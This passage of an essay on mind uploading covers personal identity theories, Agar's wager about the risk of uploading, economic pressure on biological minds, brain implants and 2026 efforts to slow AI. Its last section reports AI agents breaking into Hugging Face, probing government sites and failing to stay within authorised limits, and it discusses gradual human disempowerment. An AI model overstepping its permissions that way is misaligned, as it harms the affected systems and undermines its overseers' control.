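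This is a serious admission for anyone who recommends gradual replacement as a safe way into a machine. But two processes can produce the same arrangement of parts and still differ in who survives. If a crew replaces every plank of a ship over the years, we naturally say they still have the same ship, whereas an identical ship built from scratch would be a new one. Kurzweil's conclusion holds only if this kind of history doesn't matter for people. Chalmers, who discusses the ship, warns against relying on it too much, because what counts as the same ship may be a matter of convention, but whether Dave will wake up tomorrow doesn't seem to be.

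### Slow, fast and instant replacement

Speaks uses three hypothetical cases to show that common intuitions about survival are inconsistent. Maria has her neurons replaced one at a time, and she seems to survive. Caleb watches a machine create DigiCaleb, an improved synthetic version of himself. If Caleb then took cyanide, he couldn't expect to live on as DigiCaleb. Emily goes through the same procedure as Caleb, except that the machine destroys her body just before creating DigiEmily. Destroying her body first can hardly improve her chances of survival, so she seems to die.

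These judgements lead to four claims:

1. A person can survive slow replacement.
2. If she can survive slow replacement, she can survive fast replacement.
3. If she can survive fast replacement, she can survive instant replacement.
4. She can't survive instant replacement.

The first three imply that she can survive instant replacement, so at least one of the four must be false.

The step from fast to instant replacement is probably the easiest to reject. If surgeons replaced 86 billion neurons one by one over an hour, they would replace about 480,000, less than a thousandth of 1 percent, in the 20 milliseconds that a signal might take to cross the brain. The partly artificial brain could therefore go on thinking throughout. If the procedure took a thousandth of a second, it would be over before any signal had crossed the brain, and no partly artificial brain would have had a thought. Someone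 who believes that a mind has to keep running while its parts change can therefore accept fast replacement but not instant replacement. However, she would have to admit that there is no sharp line between the two, and explain why people survive deep anaesthesia, when conscious thought stops.

Theories of personal identity resolve the contradiction in different ways. The table gives their likely verdicts, assuming that the upload is conscious.

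| Theory | What survival requires | Slow replacement | Instant destructive upload | Upload that leaves the brain intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | the same living brain or organism | death | death | the biological person is the original |
| Psychological | memories and other mental states that continue in the right way | survival | survival | two people with good claims to be the original |
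| Closest-continuer | a successor more closely related to the original than any other | survival | survival | the biological person is the original |

The closest-continuer theory fits many intuitions, but it makes Dave's survival depend on what happens to another body. Suppose technicians create DigiDave and mean to destroy Dave's brain, but the equipment jams. Under the theory, DigiDave then isn't Dave, although DigiDave himself is the same as he would have been if the equipment had worked.

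The psychological theory is harder to defend when both Daves exist. They can soon have different thoughts and experiences, so they are different people and can't both be identical to Dave. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that a person can survive as two people without being identical to either, and that this kind of survival is what matters. Chalmers thinks this is the best reply for someone optimistic about uploading, though it doesn't settle which of the two would own Dave's property.

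Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a person to survive. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers in which 34 percent favoured a psychological theory of personal identity and 17 percent a biological one. The survey had no question about uploading, but it had one about a machine that destroys a person and builds a duplicate from new matter. Thirty-eight percent leaned towards calling this survival and 31 percent towards calling it death.

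### Corabi and Schneider's doubts

The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider are pessimistic about both instant and gradual uploading. They argue that objects don't jump from place to place, yet an uploaded person might be in Australia at one moment and in a computer in the United States at the next. Chalmers answers that a university can move by decree without passing through the places in between. This shows that some things can jump, but people may be more like tables than universities.

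Corabi and Schneider think gradual uploading has the same problem, because at some moment a computer has to assemble the data and create the new being. Chalmers replies that there is no such moment, because each new part works within the original system from the start, so the brain goes from 1 percent artificial to 2 percent and so on.

They also argue that if gradual uploading preserved a stream of consciousness, it could continue that stream in two places. Chalmers doubts that two growing copies could both be working parts of the same brain, but if they could, he would treat the case like slowly splitting a brain in two. Even if gradual replacement avoided creating a second Dave during the procedure, a technician could pause him once he was running as software and start him again on two machines. Both of the resulting people would have equally good claims to be the man who began the treatment.

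Pete Mandik has suggested that minds might be abstract, like the plot of a novel. A publisher can print a thousand copies of a novel without creating a thousand stories, so two uploads might share one mind. His joint chapter with Schneider presents this idea and her objection to it. Abstract things don't change or cause anything, whereas minds do both, so she thinks a mind could at most be a particular running copy of a program. Mandik's idea also leaves out much of what people want from survival. If BioDave, the biological original, burns his hand, his upload DigiDave feels nothing, even if they count as one mind.

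In *She won't be me*, the psychologist Susan Blackmore denies that there is a lasting self to lose. On her account, each time she seems to be conscious there is a new, short-lived self, and a moment earlier there may have been a different one or none at all. If she is right, uploading neither destroys nor saves a lasting self, because no self lasts even through an ordinary day.

*The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* develops this into an objection to the usual case for becoming posthuman. The usual reason for wanting to make the change assumes that personal identity is a further fact, beyond a person's physical and psychological characteristics, because otherwise survival wouldn't matter in the way people think it does. But the usual reason for believing that uploading would work assumes that identity is only a matter of patterns in those characteristics. Moravec is open to this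 objection because he held that a person is preserved if the pattern and process in her head and body are preserved. Someone could avoid it by caring about something other than her own survival, such as completing her work. But a person who replaces her brain because she is afraid of dying needs both assumptions, that she can survive as a pattern and that surviving this way is worth wanting.

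## Whether people would choose or be forced to replace their brains

Someone who doubts that she would survive as a machine has a good reason to keep her brain. She might still have it replaced a little at a time, if each operation seemed harmless or if refusing put her at too great a disadvantage. Machines could also take her place without anyone operating on her. These outcomes have different causes, so evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the others.

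### Faster friends

In *Survival, AI, and cognitive enhancement*, Speaks asks his audience to imagine the year 2045. Surgeons can replace clusters of neurons with faster silicon devices, and many of your friends have had this done. You do worse than they do and suspect they find you boring, so you have part of your brain replaced. Speaks thinks replacing the rest would then seem "irresistible", because you would have no obvious reason to keep the part that performs worst. Next you get a better memory, then artificial organs, until nothing biological is left.

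Schneider and Mandik tell a similar story that runs from 2025 to 2250. It begins with a wireless internet connection for the retina and extra circuits for short-term memory, and ends with a person made entirely of silicon. They find it hard to imagine that most people would turn down better health, longer life and greater intelligence. As in Kurzweil's merger, the change is gradual, so nobody has to make a single decision to stop being biological.

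A slow brain limits a fast implant, which gives Speaks some support. The table is again based on the assumption that the artificial parts work instantly and the neurons work no faster than before.

| Share of the work done by artificial parts | Overall speed compared with a normal brain |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Most of the gain in speed comes from the later operations. Someone who had replaced nine tenths of her brain to become ten times faster could become a hundred times faster by replacing most of what was left. So people would have only a weak reason to start, though a strong one to continue once most of the brain was replaced. Starting is also harder because a fast part can disrupt the slower parts around it. Speaks's story is therefore least convincing at the beginning, where friends with partly artificial brains are already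 much quicker than everyone else.

People who otherwise have no reason to replace their brains might do so to compete with others, even if no one ends up better off. Suppose that being faster than a friend is worth 5 points to you, being slower is worth -5, and the risk of the operation is worth -2. If your friend hasn't had the operation, you gain 3 by having it. If she has, you lose 2 by having it and 5 by refusing. You do better to have it either way, and so does she, but if you both have it, you are each 2 points worse off than if neither had.

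Real upgrades would presumably also bring benefits that don't depend on beating anyone, and few friendships depend on who thinks fastest. If the operation's risk counted as a loss of more than 5 points, you would do better to refuse it whether or not your friend accepted.

### Agar's wager

The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, argues that the risk is large enough to make uploading irrational, and that nobody can remove it. He models his argument on Pascal's wager, in which Blaise Pascal recommended belief in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. In Agar's version, you survive as a conscious upload if Kurzweil is right, but you die and leave behind an upload with no mind if Searle is right that computers can't think.

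Agar supposes that someone is 80 percent confident in Kurzweil's view. That is high for a disputed question in philosophy, but it leaves a 20 percent chance that replacing the brain means death. Agar gives no values for the outcomes, so the values below are illustrative. Death counts as 0, and a long biological life with every enhancement that leaves the brain intact counts as 100.

| Choice | Kurzweil is right (80%) | Searle is right (20%) | Expected value |
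|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the brain | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Upload, if an upload's life is 10 percent better | 110 | 0 | 88 |
| Upload, if an upload's life is twice as good | 200 | 0 | 160 |

If life with a biological brain is worth 100 and death is worth 0, uploading with a 20 percent risk of death is the better bet when an upload's life is worth more than 125. The risk therefore doesn't settle the matter by itself, and Agar also needs to show that uploading would bring only a modest improvement.

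Agar first considers what people could have without uploading. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey hopes that treatments for ageing will eventually add years to people's lives faster than the years pass, which would allow lifespans of a thousand years or more. Agar argues that this is likely to come before uploading, which would need a complete understanding of the brain, but he doesn't rely on de Grey's dates. If he is right, people who could upload would already be healthy, long-lived and somewhat more intelligent than we are.

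Agar also argues that the extra powers of an upload would matter less to such people than their size suggests. Most of us would prefer a one-in-ten chance of a million dollars to a one-in-a-thousand chance of a hundred million, although both are worth 100,000 dollars on average, because the first million buys most of what we want. Similarly, a mind that worked a million times faster wouldn't have a life a million times better. Its life might even be worse by our present standards if it no longer cared about its children.

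This is plausible about speed but less convincing about safety. A biological person can't keep a spare copy of herself, so even a body that never aged would eventually have a fatal accident. An upload with backups might live far longer. Someone who valued those extra years could easily put the value of an upload's life above 125.

Agar also omits a third possibility, that the upload is conscious but is somebody else. If a person gave herself an 80 percent chance of avoiding this outcome as well, her chance of surviving would be 64 percent, and an upload's life would have to be worth more than 156.

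### Replies to the wager

Agar had written that the wager requires only some possibility that Searle is right. The philosopher Neil Levy replied in *Searle's Wager* (2011) that a rule against any action that might cause death would forbid far too much, including crossing the road. According to a summary published by IEET, Levy added that the rule would also forbid the brain implants Agar approves of, since replacing even one part of the brain might conceivably end consciousness.

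In *On the irrationality of mind-uploading* (2012), Agar conceded that the size of the risk matters but argued that it is large enough, as John Danaher explains in *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014). Agar said that when informed and honest people disagree with us, we should take seriously the possibility that they are right. He was confident that the world is entirely physical, but he wouldn't bet his life on it for a small prize. Danaher suspects that this example merely restates the wager. He seems to be right, because Agar and Kurzweil disagree about whether the prize is small.

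Levy also objected that Agar judged the benefits from our point of view but the losses from that of future people. To someone already rich, another million dollars means little, but another 150 million might mean a lot. People who had lived for centuries might likewise be tired of biological pleasures and eager for something new. Levy is right that we can't make the choice for them, but the better their lives were, the more they would have to lose. If enhancement raised the value of a biological life from 100 to 500, an upload's life would have to be worth more than 625.

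Agar admits that the wager is much weaker for someone who is dying. In *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, Gäb (2023) imagines a man offering to upload a hospital patient on the last day of her life. Gäb thinks that nobody knows what makes an experience one person's rather than another's, so nobody can say whether the patient would survive the upload. He concludes that she should probably accept anyway, because she has nothing to lose. She would lose the fee, which her family might need, but his conclusion seems right for many patients. If uploading arrived before a cure for ageing, everyone would eventually be in her position.

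Uploading might also change what a person wants in ways she couldn't understand beforehand, so she would have to choose between two lives while knowing only one of them. In *マインド・アップローディングを選ぶことは合理的か* (2024), a Japanese review of the debate, Sato and Ota argue that such a choice could still be rational.

### What people would actually do

Even if uploading is irrational, many people might do it. Agar expects people to see that it is a bad bet, but he concedes that people do many irrational things. If the first uploads said they were conscious and glad they had done it, philosophers might doubt them, but their friends and relatives probably wouldn't.

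Opinion surveys don't yet show how many people would accept the risk of never waking up after uploading. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* found that people's approval of uploading was related to their beliefs about an afterlife. The participants read a story in which tiny robots replace a researcher's nerve cells one by one, his body collapses, and he wakes up inside a computer. Because they were told that he wakes up, their answers don't show how they would weigh the chance that he doesn't.

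Gradual replacement makes the risk easier to overlook. Agar's argument applies to scanning and copying a brain, and also to the operation that makes electronic circuits, instead of neurons, the main basis of a person's mind. Danaher, in IEET's version of his series, says it applies only to scanning and copying. Agar recommends replacing peripheral parts, such as those that process vision, and stopping well before circuits become the main basis of the mind. But a person might not notice when she had reached that point. Agar compares her to a patient with Alzheimer's disease whose electronic assistant supplies every forgotten name, except that she doesn't know the assistant is there. By his reasoning, the operations that add the most speed may also be the most dangerous.

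Schneider and Mandik describe a cautious policy of not replacing any part of the brain until someone has confirmed that consciousness survives. If no test can confirm this, the policy amounts to a permanent ban.

Cautious people might also end up outnumbered. Mandik (2015), in *Metaphysical Daring as a Posthuman Survival Strategy*, compares Mary, who believes she can survive as a digital backup, with Bob, who doesn't. Mary makes many copies of herself, which inherit her tendency to make copies and so make more, while Bob makes none. Eventually most of the beings who express a view say that uploading works, and they would say so even if every upload had been unconscious.

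The same process would favour people who were satisfied with poor copies. Mandik cites Moravec's estimate that a brain holds about 10^15 bits, and the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt's estimate that one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits, is enough to record a person's memories and personality. Someone who accepted the lower figure could store 125 copies of herself in the space needed for one copy at the higher figure. Mandik's argument is a good reason to expect that uploads would become common once they were possible, but it gives Bob no reason to become one. He can go on living as before unless the uploads take something he needs.

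### Comparative advantage and wages

According to the principle of comparative advantage, people gain from trade by doing what they are relatively least bad at, even if someone else does everything better. This is economists' standard reply to the view, held by many people, that slower minds will be displaced because employers will have no use for them.

Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals, while a woman can write one report or cook one meal. The machine gives up five reports for every meal it cooks, but she gives up only one. If she trades each meal for three reports, she gets three reports an hour instead of one, and the machine's owner gets each meal for three reports instead of five. The online essay *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that this holds just as strongly for machines with human-level intelligence, because a machine doing one job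 can't do another at the same time.

But the price of her meals depends on how scarce machines are. If anyone can run another machine for $1 an hour, 20 meals cost $1 to cook, and nobody will pay her more than five cents for one. She still gains from trade, but she can't live on five cents an hour. A reader of the same essay similarly argued that if robots cost a twentieth as much as human workers, a person who earned $30 an hour could compete only by accepting $1.50.

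*On comparative advantage and AGI* compares people with horses, which still have work in sport and leisure. Nothing in economics guarantees that everyone who wants a job will find one, or that it will pay enough. Some customers will pay extra for a human athlete, entertainer or companion, but it's unclear whether there would be enough of this work for billions of people.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, thinks machines able to do all human work could push pay below what a person needs to stay alive. Machine workers could multiply faster than the things they need to work with, so each extra worker would add less output. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts his odds of this at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century. These odds rest largely on a judgement about when such machines will arrive, which no model of wages can predict.

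In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo is less pessimistic about pay. In his model, machines do all the work that growth depends on, and wages approach the value of the computing needed to do the same work. Average pay ends up higher than before, although workers' share of total income falls towards zero.

These forecasts differ partly over whether people and machines would compete for anything scarce. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person, and solar panels on that much land would supply roughly 20 kilowatts on average. If a machine that did one person's work used 1 kilowatt, the land could support one person or about twenty machines, and its owner could earn more from the machines. This would matter only after machines had used up deserts and other land where nobody grows food. Until then, falling prices might help people more than competition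 hurt them.

### Losing influence without losing a brain

A person who can't earn a living wouldn't necessarily replace her brain. She might live on savings, a pension or public money, or she might starve. Replacing her brain wouldn't necessarily help her earn a living, either. If an AI system does her job for one dollar an hour, and an upload of her needs ten times as much computing, the upload would cost ten dollars an hour to run but could earn only one. Uploads that ran more cheaply would still have to compete with their own copies. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson expected this competition to push the wages of brain emulations down to roughly the cost of running them. The need to earn a living is therefore a poor reason to upload, unless the upload is better value than machines designed for the work.

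Poverty wouldn't be inevitable in such an economy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* suggests that output might grow by 25 percent a year or more, and at 25 percent it would be about nine times as large after ten years. Wages are now slightly more than half of the world's income, so less than 6 percent of that output would equal everything that workers earn today. But people might no longer have enough power to claim that share.

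*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) gives reasons to fear that people would not freely choose to replace their brains. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and films and ideas need people to make and spread them. If AI took over these roles one at a time, institutions would have less and less reason to look after people, even if no AI rebelled. A government that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI could ignore its citizens more safely, as some governments with large oil revenues already do. The losses would also reinforce one another, since people with less money have less political influence, which makes it harder for them to protect the money they have.

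Unlike horses, which never had votes or owned land, people would start with nearly all the wealth and legal authority. They could tax the owners of machines early or spread ownership widely, and they could use AI to watch over their interests. These are good reasons to think people could prevent this outcome, but they might not, because each step toward it, such as buying a cheaper service, looks harmless.

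If Kulveit and his colleagues are right, the greatest threat to biological brains is that people will lose control over the resources that keep them alive, without anyone pressing them to become machines. This could lead to extinction or inferiority, the first and third of Chalmers's options, rather than the integration he prefers.

### Connecting to fast machines

People could also use fast machines without becoming machines themselves. Brain implants are the most direct way, but so far they are medical devices for people with severe disabilities. Neuralink reported in January 2026 that 21 people had joined its trials. Its first participant, who is paralysed from the shoulders down, can convey about 8 bits a second by moving a cursor. Other researchers have turned brain signals directly into words. In *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, Willett and colleagues (2023) reported a rate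 of 62 words a minute for a woman with the nerve disease ALS, though about one word in four was wrong. Card and colleagues (2024) reached 97.5 percent accuracy at about 32 words a minute with a man who also had ALS.

The table converts these rates into bits in the same way as Zheng and Meister's estimate for typing, at one bit per character.

| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
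| Implant, Card and colleagues | 32 | about 3 |
| Implant, Willett and colleagues | 62 | about 5 |
| Expert typing | 120 | 10 |
| Speaking | 160 | about 13 |

These implants greatly help people who can't speak, but a healthy person would communicate faster by talking. Some companies have larger ambitions. Neuralink says it wants to restore independence to patients now and "unlock human potential tomorrow", and Elon Musk has long described its purpose as a merger with AI. In January 2026 Merge Labs, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, announced about 250 million dollars in funding. It hopes to connect brains with AI using ultrasound and specially designed molecules, without putting electrodes into brain tissue. None of these devices has yet made a healthy person think faster.

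Whether a slow brain would hold back a fast machine depends on what the brain has to do. If a person had to approve everything the machine did, she would slow it down a lot. A language model that writes 100 words a second produces 360,000 words an hour, which would take her about 25 hours to read. But if she set the machine a goal in one minute, left it to work for a day and then looked at the result, the work would go at nearly the machine's speed. She would understand less of it, and would have to rely on summaries or on other machines to check it.

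Chess shows how a partnership between humans and computers can change. In 2005, two amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had computers. Chess programs are now so strong that a human partner seldom improves their moves and often makes them worse. Yet people still play, and they use the programs to learn without having to replace any part of their brains.

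Competition between companies works in a similar way. A company that needs faster decisions can let its machines make more of them, which is cheaper and quicker than replacing its managers' brains. Economic pressure is therefore more likely to take decisions away from people than to make them replace their brains. Replacement would appeal mainly, and perhaps very strongly, to people who wanted to follow for themselves what the machines were doing.

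### The slowdowns of 2026

Sutton thinks succession is inevitable partly because humanity can't agree to refuse it. Events in 2026 provide some evidence on whether anyone can slow AI development, though they concern training models, not replacing brains.

OpenAI (2026) reported in *Path to Astra* that, after the discovery that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, it paused part of its training for two weeks in August and held its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Later that month, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that the company had paused training again after further incidents and would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably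 stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

These decisions show that a leading company can stop for a while even when stopping is expensive. They also show that a company can steer development to some extent, since OpenAI withheld a particular model because of how it behaved. But not all of its competitors stopped. On 30 September, 9to5Google reported in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* that Google had presented its next system.

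Short pauses have little effect on long forecasts. If every company in the world paused for two weeks each year and otherwise kept its usual pace, 19 years of progress would take about 19 years and nine months. Kurzweil's date would move from 2045 to 2046.

A lasting slowdown would require companies and governments to act together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither promise limits how fast a company may develop AI. In February, Anthropic had weakened an earlier commitment to pause development if it lacked safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to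 avoid slowing development* that the company would now pause for that reason only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Governments went no further. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary, according to NDTV Profit. The United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI, which are a precondition for a joint limit but not a limit themselves. By early October 2026, companies had delayed particular projects, but nobody had slowed the field as a whole. Failure to agree within a few months is weak evidence that agreement is impossible, especially since the incidents that alarmed people were so recent.

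Brain replacement might be easier to control than AI because it would require surgery or something similar on identifiable people, and most countries already regulate medical devices and operations. Governments have had some success with comparable technologies. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but nobody has produced a confirmed human clone, and a Chinese court sent the scientist He Jiankui to prison after he created babies with edited genes. But those technologies offered their users little advantage, while a much faster mind would offer a great deal. Regulators would also find it hard to ban an implant that cured blindness merely because it also improved healthy people's sight. Governments might still restrict such operations but fail to slow AI, in which case most people would keep their biological brains and live among machines that think much faster.
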